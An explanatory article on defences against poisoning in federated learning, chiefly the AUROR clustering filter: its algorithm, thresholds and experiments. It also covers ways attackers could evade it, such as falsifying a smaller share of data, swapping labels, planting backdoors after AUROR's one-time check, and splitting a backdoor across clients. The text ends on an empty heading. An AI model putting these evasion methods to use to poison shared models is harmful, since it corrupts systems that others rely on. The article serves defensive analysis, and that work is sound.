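# Screening client updates in federated learning: the AUROR clustering defence and related filters

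## What does it mean to screen client updates, and why do servers do it?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the aggregation step, the server combines the updates into one change to the shared model, usually by averaging them. Then a new round begins. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's keyboard Gboard uses federated learning to predict the next word and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

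The server never sees the training data, so it cannot directly tell whether a client trained on false examples or made up its update. One response is screening, or filtering, in which the server examines the updates before aggregation and leaves some clients' updates out entirely. AUROR, which Shiqi Shen, Shruti Tople and Prateek Saxena published in 2016, was an early filter of this kind. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it vital to detect and exclude malicious clients. However, a server can judge a client only by its update, and an honest client with unusual data can look a lot like an attacker.

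### One round of training

The name and the basic procedure come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A round has three steps:

1. The server selects $n$ clients and sends each of them the current model, a vector of parameters $w$.
2. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data and returns its update $g_i$, the difference between the parameters it ends with and the ones it received.
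3. The server computes the average update, $\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n)$, and adds it to $w$.

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds. Some studies of attacks drop the weights, including *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences. Training repeats the round hundreds or thousands of times. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues tested for reading handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, so each client's update contains that many numbers.

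Of the $n$ clients, $f$ are malicious. The server does not know which ones, and usually does not know $f$ either. The number of clients varies enormously between systems. Khan and colleagues distinguish "cross-silo" systems, in which up to about a hundred organisations all take part in every round, from "cross-device" systems, in which the server selects a tiny fraction of thousands or even billions of devices each round.

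### How one client can drag the average

Suppose a server averages ten clients' updates to a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9. The average would be 1.0 if the tenth client also sent 1.0. But the tenth client sends −19, which makes the total −10 and the average −1.0, so the shared model moves the same distance in the opposite direction.

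The attacker could have picked any other result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make the average equal any vector $u$ it likes, and that the same goes for any weighted sum that gives every client some weight. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) The proof takes one line. The client sends

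$$g_n = n u - (g_1 + \dots + g_{n-1}),$$

the honest contributions cancel, and $u$ is left. In the example, $10 \times (-1) - 9 = -19$. To hit $u$ exactly the attacker must know what everyone else sends, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. Without that knowledge it cannot choose the result precisely, but a large enough number will still push the average as far as it wants.

A value of −19 among ones is easy to spot, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that malicious clients that send only moderate values are difficult to detect, and that even a few of them can do significant damage.

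It is less clear how much of this applies to very large systems. Khan and colleagues simulated training a language model on posts by some 300,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, using plain averaging and no defence. An attack meant to worsen the model's overall performance did serious harm when 20% of the clients were malicious, but had no effect below 2%. Since 20% would mean taking over about 60,000 devices, they consider an attack on that scale impractical. The result covers only the attack they ran, and Blanchard's lemma still holds for a client that sends a big enough update. But the simulation suggests that filters are most needed where clients are few, or where the attacker wants something subtler than general damage.

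### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through what clients contribute. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies only the training data, and the client then trains normally. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied the simplest version, label flipping, in which malicious clients might relabel every picture of an airplane as a bird. The attacker needs to know nothing about the model and doesn't have to tamper with the software. In model poisoning, the attacker falsifies the update itself, as the tenth client did above. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), who introduced model poisoning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found it far more powerful than data poisoning.

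Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning because the model may become unusable. A targeted attack causes errors only on particular inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the attacker chooses a feature that triggers the error. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird and otherwise works normally.

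### Three ways to respond

In screening, the server excludes some updates entirely and averages the rest. It must be able to read each update, so screening cannot be used with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

The server can also keep every client but reduce the influence of suspicious ones, either by giving them less weight or by limiting the size of their updates. A common way to limit size is clipping, where the server replaces $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / M)$. This shrinks any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged.

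The server can instead use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme values can move the result. Yin and colleagues analysed two such rules, each applied to one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean discards the largest fraction $\beta$ of the values and the smallest fraction $\beta$, then averages the rest.

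Researchers classify these defences differently. Khan and colleagues count the median and the trimmed mean as filtering, since both discard values. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates defences that remove clients from defences that only limit what malicious clients can do. This second division is more useful for judging filters. A trimmed mean may drop a client's value for one parameter and keep its value for the next, so it doesn't classify whole clients and can't wrongly remove one.

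The table compares the responses using the ten clients from above. In the middle column, the tenth client is the attacker, so the right answer is the honest clients' average, 1.0. In the last column, the tenth client is honest but has unusual data. Its true update is −3, so the right answer is the average of all ten, 0.6.

| Server's rule | Tenth client malicious, sends −19 | Tenth client honest, sends −3 |
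|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Exclude the tenth client | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clip updates to size 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.975 | 0.975 |

Every rule except the plain average gives the same result in both columns. Exclusion gives exactly the right result against the attacker, but it also ignores the honest client completely. Clipping lets both the attacker and the unusual honest client keep some influence. Dou and colleagues object to all defences that leave malicious clients in the system because the attacker keeps some influence.

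### The honest majority

Blanchard and colleagues observe that the median always lies between two values that honest clients sent, as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Most filters also assume an honest majority in some form. They treat whatever most clients do as normal, so honest clients look abnormal once attackers are the majority.

The exact condition depends on the method. In Zhang and colleagues' list, most defences need $2f + 1 < n$. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, needs $2f + 2 < n$, and Bulyan, which adds a second step to Krum, needs $n \ge 4f + 3$. With ten clients, these conditions allow at most four, three and one malicious clients respectively.

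A filter that looks at one round at a time needs most of the clients in that round to be honest, and an honest majority in the whole population does not guarantee this. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients, of whom five took part in each of 200 rounds. If 10% of the 50 are malicious and the server draws the five at random, attackers will outnumber honest clients in about one of the 200 rounds. If 20% are malicious, this will happen in about ten rounds.

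### When honest clients differ

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples are effectively a random sample from the same pool. Honest updates then differ only by chance, so a client that stands out is suspect. McMahan and colleagues did not expect IID data in practice, because the data on a phone reflect one user's habits. Data whose distribution differs from client to client are called non-IID.

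To study non-IID data, researchers usually split a standard dataset unevenly among clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how much clients differ. All clients have the same mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Skew lowers accuracy even without an attacker. In one of their configurations, plain averaging fell to around 35% accuracy when the data was highly skewed, against 86% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

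The label "non-IID" therefore means little without the value of $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5 for their benchmark, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats the same value as severe heterogeneity, but Khan and colleagues use values as low as 0.1. Khan and colleagues found that about half of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used IID data, which makes defence easier.

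They tested the trimmed mean on a classifier of clothing images trained with 100 clients. Without an attack, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy only from 88% to 86%. With 20 malicious clients carrying out an untargeted attack, the same change reduced it from 80% to 59%. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie further apart when data are more varied, so a malicious one can hide among them. Some honest updates also lie far from the rest, which is a second problem for a filter.

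### Measuring a filter

Five measures recur in tests of filters:

- The **detection rate** is the share of malicious clients that the filter excludes.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of malicious clients that it lets through, or one minus the detection rate.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest clients that it excludes.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of targeted inputs on which the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer.
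- The **accuracy drop** is the fall in the share of all test inputs that the model gets right, compared with training without an attack.

A filter can bring its false positive rate to zero by excluding nobody, or its false negative rate to zero by excluding everybody, so neither rate is enough on its own. Some papers merge the two into a single "detection accuracy", the share of all clients that the filter classifies correctly, but this can hide which kind of error the filter makes. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, a filter that compares each client's update with a prediction from its past ones, on handwriting from 300 clients, 60 of them malicious. It had a false positive rate of 0 and a false negative rate of 1, so it caught none of the malicious clients, yet its detection accuracy works out to 80%. *FLAegis* (2025) reports a detector that also scored close to 80%, in a test with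 no malicious clients. All of its errors were therefore false positives, which means it excluded about a fifth of the honest clients.

Accuracy drop can also miss serious damage. When 40% of the clients in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments relabelled dogs as cats, the model stopped recognising dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are one class in ten, so misclassifying all of them can lower overall accuracy by at most ten points. The attack success rate catches this kind of damage if it is compared with the rate before the attack. Before any attack, their model mistook 200 of the 1,000 test dogs for cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes for birds. A success rate of 20% would therefore be no higher than normal for the dogs, but far above normal for the airplanes.

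The accuracy figure can hide false positives in the same way. If a filter removes a few honest clients with rare data, the model gets worse mainly for them and people like them, so the average over a large test set hardly changes. Results for each client would show the loss, but only 4% of the 50 papers in Khan and colleagues' survey reported them.

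## How does AUROR decide which clients to exclude?

AUROR collects updates from every client for the first ten rounds, then decides once which clients to exclude. It finds the parameters on which the clients' values fall into two clearly separated groups and excludes any client in the smaller group on more than half of those parameters. The server then retrains the model without the excluded clients.

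### The 2016 setting

*AUROR*, by Shen, Tople and Saxena, uses the term "indirect collaborative deep learning" for an arrangement much like federated learning. AUROR protects a system that Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) designed in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* for users such as hospitals, which often may not share patient records. In each round, a client trains for one epoch, a full pass over its own data. Shokri and Shmatikov call the resulting change in a parameter its gradient. The client selects some of its gradients, for example the largest tenth, limits each to the range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$, masks it with random noise and uploads it.

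The server adds every gradient it receives to the shared parameters. These gradients contain noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which makes it hard to tell from an upload whether a particular example was in the client's data. Shen and colleagues call the noisy gradients "masked features", so one masked feature is one client's value for one parameter.

Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that participants might be curious about each other's data but would follow the procedure. They suggested that clients could upload anonymously, so that a curious server could not link one client's updates to each other. AUROR does not assume that participants follow the procedure. It gives up the privacy of anonymous uploads because it has to link each client's updates to find the clients that repeatedly fall in the smaller group.

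Selective sharing also leads to missing values. If each client uploads only a tenth of its gradients, many will have no value for a given parameter. Shen and colleagues describe comparing the values from all users but do not explain how AUROR handles missing ones.

### What the attackers can do

In Shen and colleagues' threat model, $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, with $f < n/2$. These clients know which learning algorithm the system uses, and they can collude. They can add fake examples to their training data or mislabel real ones. Shen and colleagues give the example of a company that could gain control of a minority of clients by bribing users to rate its products highly.

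The attackers can alter only their own training data. They cannot see anyone else's data, and their updates come from ordinary training on the false examples. This is data poisoning without model poisoning, so the threat model does not cover the client that sent −19 to reverse the average.

AUROR depends on attackers being able to change only their training data. They then have limited control over the update that training produces, so the false data may leave a trace in it. An attacker who writes the update directly could put honest-looking values in the parameters that AUROR checks and do the damage through the others.

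### Why false labels leave a trace

Shen and colleagues start from the observations that honest clients with similar data produce similar gradients, and that false data shifts the gradients of some parameters much more than others. They call the strongly affected parameters "indicative features."

They present this as an empirical finding, but for one kind of parameter it is easy to see why it should hold. A model that classifies digits has a bias for each digit in its last layer, a number that makes the digit more or less likely as an answer whatever the image. With the loss function that such models normally use (cross-entropy), the slope of a client's average error with respect to the bias for digit $c$ is

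$$\bar{p}_c - s_c,$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to $c$ on the client's images, and $s_c$ is the share of those images labelled $c$. Training moves the bias in the opposite direction from the slope.

An untrained model gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. For an honest client with equal numbers of every digit, the slope for the 8 is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. If a malicious client relabels all its sevens as eights, a fifth of its images carry the label 8 and none carry the label 7, so the slope is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ for the 8 and $0.1 - 0 = 0.1$ for the 7. Colluding clients that relabel the same digits all shift in the same direction, so they form a group. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues found indicative features only in the last layer.

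The formula also shows a weakness, because the slope depends on how many images carry a label, whether or not the label is correct. An honest client with twice the usual number of eights and no sevens would start with the same slopes on these two biases as the attacker. The method therefore works best if honest clients have similar mixes of labels, and Zhang and colleagues list it as a defence for IID data.

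### How k-means splits the clients

To find the groups, AUROR uses k-means, a standard clustering method, with $k = 2$. For a single parameter, k-means looks for the split into groups $C_1$ and $C_2$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in C_1} (x_i - m_1)^2 + \sum_{i \in C_2} (x_i - m_2)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is client $i$'s value and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages of the two groups, known as their centres. The usual procedure starts with two guesses for the centres and assigns each client to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its clients, and repeats both steps until no client changes group.

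Take ten clients, A to J, with these gradients for one parameter:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.019 |

Suppose the procedure starts from a poor guess, with B's and F's values as the centres. A, B, C, E and G are nearer to B's value, and D, F, H, I and J are nearer to F's. The centres move to the averages of these groups, 0.0106 and −0.0086. D and F are now closer to the upper centre, so they switch groups. The centres move again, to 0.010 and −0.020, and no more clients switch. The final groups are {A, B, C, D, E, F, G} and {H, I, J}.

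Each real client supplies ten values per parameter, one from each of the first ten epochs. Shen and colleagues chose ten because honest and malicious clients already differ enough by then, and because stopping early saves computation. They don't say how they combine the ten values. A server could average them, or treat each client's ten values as the coordinates of a point and run k-means on the points. Shen and colleagues also note that another clustering algorithm could replace k-means.

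A clustering method of this kind always finds two groups. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) makes this point about a related defence that runs k-means on a model's internal responses to training examples. The examples fall into two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned them. A split alone is not evidence of an attack, so AUROR needs further tests.

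### The algorithm in order

1. For each parameter, k-means splits the clients into two clusters, using their gradients from the first ten epochs.
2. AUROR measures the distance between the two centres. If it is greater than a threshold $\alpha$, the parameter is an indicative feature. Otherwise AUROR drops the parameter.
3. On each indicative feature, AUROR marks a cluster as suspicious if it contains fewer than $n/2$ clients.
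4. For each client, AUROR calculates the share of indicative features on which the client was in the suspicious cluster.
5. If this share is greater than a second threshold, $\tau = 50\%$, AUROR excludes the client.
6. The server trains the model again with the remaining clients.

In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.02 and the model has four parameters. The gradients in the table above belong to parameter 2.

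| Parameter | Distance between centres | Smaller cluster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | B, E, I | dropped |
| 2 | 0.030 | H, I, J | indicative |
| 3 | 0.026 | G, H, I, J | indicative |
| 4 | 0.023 | F, H, I | indicative |

H and I are in the smaller cluster on all three indicative features, J on two (67%), and F and G on one each (33%). A to E are not in it on any of the three. B and E are in the smaller cluster on parameter 1, but that parameter is not an indicative feature. AUROR excludes H, I and J, and the server retrains with the other seven clients.

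The result is sensitive to $\tau$. At 30%, AUROR would also exclude F and G, bringing the total excluded to half of all clients. At 70%, it would keep J. The procedure does not show whether J is an attacker that twice looked different from the honest clients or an honest client with unusual data.

### What the thresholds protect against

The first threshold, $\alpha$, filters out splits that reflect only chance. The clients' values for parameter 1 hardly differ, but k-means still divides them. Without $\alpha$, this split would count against B and E. A neural network has many thousands of parameters on which honest and malicious clients have similar values, so meaningless splits could easily outnumber informative ones.

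If no parameter passes $\alpha$, AUROR finds no indicative features, so it marks no clusters as suspicious and excludes nobody. This is the correct result when there is no attack, and it holds as long as $\alpha$ is larger than the natural gaps between honest clients. If $\alpha$ is too small, AUROR can find "indicative" features even when every client is honest, and if it is too large, attackers also escape exclusion.

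For each feature, AUROR distrusts the cluster that contains fewer than $n/2$ of the $n$ clients. This rule works only if most clients are honest. With six attackers out of ten clients, AUROR would exclude the honest ones. If a feature splits the clients exactly in half, AUROR distrusts neither cluster.

The second threshold, $\tau$, protects honest clients that occasionally land in the suspicious cluster, as F and G did. When Shen and colleagues had attackers relabel sevens as eights, AUROR found 64 indicative features, and two honest clients were in the suspicious cluster for three of them, or about 5%, far below the threshold. In an experiment with traffic signs, AUROR found only nine indicative features, and two honest clients were in the suspicious cluster for two of them, or 22%. Each feature matters more when there are so few, and three more appearances would have led AUROR to exclude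 these clients.

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, relaxed these safeguards when they applied AUROR to a security system in which computers report how often one program launches another. They described each client by 18 numbers and treated all 18 as indicative, without testing them against $\alpha$. They also excluded any client that was in the smaller cluster on at least four of the 18, instead of more than half. With no attack under way, this version rejected 568 of 3,149 clients, or 18%. The clients' data also differed a lot, which may explain some of the errors, so the figure is not a fair measure of AUROR as Shen and colleagues designed it.

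Marchal and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that clustering methods struggle to form groups of very unequal size. For k-means, the squares in the formula explain why. Suppose that half of the honest clients send $s$, the other half send $-s$, and a single attacker sends $-D$. k-means can isolate the attacker, or it can cut the honest clients in two and put the attacker with those at $-s$. Comparing the two sums of squares shows that it isolates the attacker only if

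$$D > s\,(1 + \sqrt{n + 1}).$$

With 31 clients, k-means singles out the attacker only if it is at least about 6.7 times as far from zero as the honest clients. With 3,001 clients, the limit is about 56 times. An attacker below the limit shares a cluster with half of the honest clients, which makes that cluster larger by one member. AUROR then marks the other honest clients as suspicious if the gap between the clusters exceeds $\alpha$.

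Shen and colleagues acknowledge that AUROR is reliable only when the share of malicious clients is above a lower limit $\varepsilon$ that varies by data set. They argue that when the share is below this limit, the attackers are too few to do much harm, and they tested this claim.

### What the paper leaves open

Shen and colleagues give no general procedure for choosing $\alpha$ for new data. They used 0.02 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.0045 for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They explain that $\alpha$ depends on how the training data are distributed, but the server cannot see those data.

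The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the learning rate and, even more, on the limit $\gamma$ on uploaded values. A client's gradient is the total change in a parameter over an epoch, so a higher learning rate tends to widen the gaps between clients by making each training step larger. In their experiments with noise, Shokri and Shmatikov kept every uploaded value between −0.001 and 0.001. If AUROR averages each client's ten values, the centres of two clusters can be at most 0.002 apart under that limit, which is below both of its values of $\alpha$. If it treats them as ten coordinates, the maximum is $0.002 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 0.0063, which is still far below the 0.02 for MNIST. Since Shen and colleagues did find indicative features on MNIST, they must have used a looser limit there or none, but they don't report it.

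A server could set $\alpha$ by measuring how far apart honest clients usually are, but it would need rounds it knows are free of attackers. Marchal and colleagues did something similar for their other threshold, choosing the cut-off of four using 18,291 reports from an earlier week that they assumed were harmless. A new system has no such history, and if attackers were active during calibration, the server would treat the gaps they caused as normal.

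Shen and colleagues describe $\tau$ inconsistently. In their overview, they write that AUROR selects $\tau$ automatically from the input and that $\tau$ differs between applications. In the detailed design, they fix it at 50%, the value they use for both data sets. They give no rule for choosing it automatically. In the part on traffic signs, they write that AUROR marks clients that appear in suspicious clusters *less* often than $\tau$, but this contradicts the rest of the paper and is almost certainly a slip.

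### Deciding once or in every round

Many other filters make a new decision in every round. Krum, for example, chooses among only the current round's updates. FLAME, a later defence against backdoors, groups each round's updates by their direction, keeps the main group, limits the size of those updates and adds noise to the result.

Zhang and colleagues turned AUROR into a filter of this type for their benchmark. Their version selects indicative features in the same way, then clusters the clients once on all of those features together and averages the updates in the larger cluster. It does not count suspicious appearances or use $\tau$. If each client in the example sits exactly at the centre of its cluster, this version also rejects H, I and J. But if the centres on parameter 3 were 0.1 apart instead of 0.026, it would reject G too, because that one large gap would dominate the distances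 between clients. The original AUROR would keep G, since it counts each indicative feature once, however wide the gap. Benchmark results for "AUROR" may therefore not apply to the original.

Clustering every parameter is also slow. In a test on MNIST by Zhang and colleagues, their version took 194 times as long per round as plain averaging. The original version clusters the parameters only at the start, but then has to repeat the training.

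Retraining removes damage that the attackers did before AUROR identified them. A filter that works round by round cannot undo an update it has already let through. If it catches a malicious client 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the client still gets through in about 20 of 200 rounds.

However, deciding only once leaves the server exposed afterwards. It does not recheck a client that trains honestly for ten epochs and then switches to false data, and it never checks a client that joins later. Shen and colleagues' attackers poison their data from the start, so their design does not address this. AUROR also needs the same clients to take part throughout the first ten epochs, which is realistic for a group of hospitals but not for a system that picks a few phones out of millions in each round.

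An honest client that a round-by-round filter rejects by chance in 5% of rounds misses 10 rounds out of 200, whereas one that AUROR excludes by mistake misses all 200. But an honest client with unusual data tends to look unusual in every round, so a round-by-round filter may still reject it most of the time.

Some later filters use evidence from several rounds and keep checking clients. *FLDetector* (2022) flags a client only if its updates do not match the filter's predictions in multiple rounds. The server then removes the flagged clients and trains with the rest.

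## How well did AUROR work in its authors' tests?

Shen and colleagues report that AUROR identified every malicious client in their main experiments, and that the attacks rarely succeeded after the server retrained the model without those clients. But these attackers were easy to identify because all of their training data carried a single label. When attackers falsified only a small part of their data, AUROR sometimes missed all of them.

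### The experiments

Shen and colleagues simulated 30 clients on two tasks. For MNIST, they randomly assigned 2,000 of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits to each client and trained a simple network with two hidden layers. For GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes, they gave each client 1,300 images and trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. Because the split was random, every client had roughly the same mix of classes.

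Without an attack, the models classified 86% of the test digits and 84% of the test signs correctly. The digit figure is low for MNIST, where simple networks usually get well over 90% right. The noise that clients add to their uploads in Shokri and Shmatikov's system may be one cause, but Shen and colleagues do not report how much noise they used.

Three, six or nine of the 30 clients were malicious, and all of them tried to make the model mistake one class for another, such as a 1 for a 3. In the digit tests, each malicious client kept only its images of the digit to be misread, about 200 out of 2,000, copied them until it had 2,000 again, and labelled them all as the other digit. Shen and colleagues tried every pair of digits. For the traffic signs they tried two pairs: a bicycle crossing mistaken for a wild animal crossing, and a 20 km/h limit mistaken for an 80 km/h limit.

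The MNIST results in the table are averages over all pairs of digits, and the GTSRB results are for the bicycle attack. Accuracy drops are in percentage points.

| Data and share of malicious clients | Attack success, no defence | Accuracy drop, no defence | Attack success, AUROR | Accuracy drop, AUROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 65% | 9 | below 5% | 0 |
| MNIST, 20% | 91% | 16 | below 5% | 1 |
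| MNIST, 30% | 96% | 24 | below 5% | 3 |
| GTSRB, 10% | 31% | 2 | 1% | 0 |
| GTSRB, 20% | 18% | 3 | 2% | 0 |
| GTSRB, 30% | 79% | 9 | 2% | 0 |

The abstract reports a 99% success rate for the attack with only 10% of the training data poisoned, but that is the attack's best case. With the same share of data poisoned, it made the model read a 0 as a 6 in 94% of cases, but a 4 as a 0 in only 3%.

The traffic sign results are noisy. Both attacks were less successful with six malicious clients than with three, which is hard to explain unless the results vary a lot between runs. In a later test with six malicious clients, the success rate of the bicycle attack ranged from 1.6% to 57.8% under the same conditions. The fall from 79% to 2% is harder to attribute to chance, especially as AUROR had removed all nine attackers.

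### What AUROR found

AUROR found 64 indicative features when nine clients relabelled sevens as eights, and 67 when they relabelled ones as fours. It found none in the first hidden layer. Shen and colleagues also plotted a weight from that layer, and the averages of the weight's two clusters stayed close together throughout the first ten epochs.

On the traffic signs, the number of indicative features varied more. The speed limit attack produced 55 indicative features when nine clients were malicious, but 9 when three were. The final layer of that network has 2,795 parameters (64 × 43 weights and 43 biases), so AUROR based its decisions on less than 2% of them.

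Shen and colleagues mention that honest clients sometimes fell into the suspicious cluster, but they give no overall false positive rate. They state in their abstract that accuracy with AUROR is nearly unchanged when there is no attack, yet they report no run in which all 30 clients were honest. Such a run would have been useful because a server that uses a filter may go for long periods without an attack.

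### Why the attackers stood out

An honest client in these experiments has nearly equal numbers of every digit, so the slopes for its final-layer biases start near zero. A malicious client whose 2,000 images are all labelled 8 has a slope of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the bias of digit 8. Relabelling only the 7s as 8s in an otherwise normal dataset would give a slope of −0.1.

The damage to accuracy also suggests a crude attack. A model that misread every 7 but was otherwise unaffected would lose only about ten percentage points of accuracy. With nine malicious clients and no defence, accuracy fell by 24 points on average. The worst attack, which relabelled sevens as ones, lowered it by 68 points, to 18%. The model must have misread many other digits too, probably because the attackers' data trained it to give the same answer for everything. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid this,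 since users would soon notice that the model had stopped working.

### Attackers that hold back

Shen and colleagues also tested two ways of evading AUROR. The first is to use fewer malicious clients. On MNIST, AUROR caught a single malicious client among 30 every time. In the bicycle attack on GTSRB, it caught a single attacker 60% of the time, but the attack succeeded in only 3% of cases and lowered accuracy by one point. These results support their argument that very small groups of attackers can escape detection but do little harm, at least when the attackers can change only their data.

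The second way is to falsify only part of each malicious client's data. The next table shows the results when attackers tried to make the model read a 5 as a 3. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the attack success rate.

| Malicious clients | 14% of their data falsified | 18% falsified | 20% falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% / 21% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 21% |
| 20% | 0% / 34% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 45% |
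| 30% | 74% / 54% | 100% / 69% | 100% / 68% |

With six malicious clients, AUROR caught all of them when they falsified 18% of their data and none of them when they falsified 14%. A sudden change like this is to be expected from a method with a fixed threshold. If the rest of a malicious client's data is normal and it falsifies a fraction $q$, its share of threes is $q + 0.1(1 - q)$. Its slope for the 3 at the start of training is therefore

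$$0.1 - \big(q + 0.1(1 - q)\big) = -0.9\,q.$$

The trace shrinks in proportion to the amount of false data, to −0.162 at 18% false data and −0.126 at 14%. AUROR drops the parameter once the gap between the clusters is no greater than $\alpha$, even if the clients divide neatly.

The lowest level tested, 14%, was unfortunately too high to cover ordinary label flipping, in which a client relabels one class and leaves the rest of its data alone. On MNIST, this falsifies about 10% of the data, and the largest slope it causes, about 0.1 in size, is smaller than the one at 14%. Shen and colleagues did not test this simpler attack, so it is unclear whether AUROR would catch it.

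In the equivalent tests on traffic signs, attackers falsified 50%, 70% or 90% of their data. AUROR's detection rates were 33%, 70% and 100% respectively with six malicious clients, and 100%, 96% and 100% with nine. Success rates also varied with no clear pattern. With nine malicious clients, they were 16%, 60% and 32%.

### Success rates before or after exclusion?

Two results in the MNIST table appear to conflict. With 30% malicious clients and 18% false data, AUROR caught every attacker, yet the attack succeeded 69% of the time. If the server had excluded all nine attackers and retrained the model, only honest clients would have contributed to it, and in the main experiments the success rate was below 5% when that happened.

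Shen and colleagues do not explain this, but they most likely measured these success rates before AUROR excluded any clients. The traffic sign results fit this explanation. With six malicious clients and 90% false data, the bicycle attack had a success rate of 22%, even though the detection rate was 100%. That success rate is close to the 18% the attack achieved with no defence in the main experiments, and far from the 2% it achieved after retraining.

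If so, the 69% success rate is what the attackers would have achieved on an unprotected server, and it doesn't mean that AUROR failed. The results with partial detection are harder to interpret. Where AUROR caught 74% of the attackers, the success rate after exclusion was probably below the 54% in the table, but Shen and colleagues do not report it. The result with a detection rate of 0% is the clearest. If AUROR excluded nobody, the model stayed the same and the attackers kept their success rate of 34%.

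### The "strong guarantee"

Shen and colleagues write that AUROR provides "a strong guarantee against evasion" because an attacker who evades it, even with an optimal strategy, can have only a limited effect. They base these claims on experiments. They do not prove a limit on an evading attacker's success rate or state what that limit would be.

The experiments are also too few to find the attackers' best strategy. They cover nine combinations for one pair of digits, six for one pair of signs, and the tests with a single attacker. With nine malicious clients and 14% false data, AUROR caught most of the attackers, but at 12% or 13% it might have caught none. The attack's success rate could then have been well above 34%, since it was 54% with 14% false data before AUROR excluded any clients.

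An attacker could also swap two labels, for example by relabelling its fives as threes and its threes as fives. Each label would still make up a tenth of its data, so the gradients for its biases would start out the same as an honest client's. AUROR might still detect the attack from the final layer's weights, which depend on the images as well as the labels, but Shen and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

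Shen and colleagues consider 34% too low for the attackers to reach their goal, which is also debatable. One of their examples is a spammer who corrupts a spam filter, and a spammer might be satisfied if a third of the messages got through. On the other hand, they do not report how often the model mistook a 5 for a 3 before the attack. A model that gets 14% of digits wrong probably made this mistake fairly often, so the attack may have added less than 34 points.

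### An objection from 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that AUROR is not effective in federated learning, partly because it assumes a single attacker, which they consider unrealistic. But the AUROR paper states that all malicious clients can collude, and its main experiments have up to nine of them working towards the same goal. "A single attacker" may mean one person who controls several clients, but those experiments cover that case too.

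Their argument about timing is stronger. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a single malicious client to plant a backdoor in a single round, the model's accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%. In a word-prediction task, backdoors planted in very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted late in training tended to last. An attacker would therefore do best to wait until after AUROR's only check.

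Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker with five of 100 clients could split a backdoor among them. The malicious updates looked normal in size, and the backdoor worked half the time. This is weaker evidence against AUROR, which compares clients one parameter at a time and does not check the overall size of their updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no detection rate for AUROR, and their attackers also falsify updates directly, which Shen and colleagues' threat model excludes. Apart from their objection that a server should not see individual updates, their case is mainly that this threat model is too narrow. That does not cast doubt on the results Shen and colleagues obtained within it.

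### Conditions outside the tests

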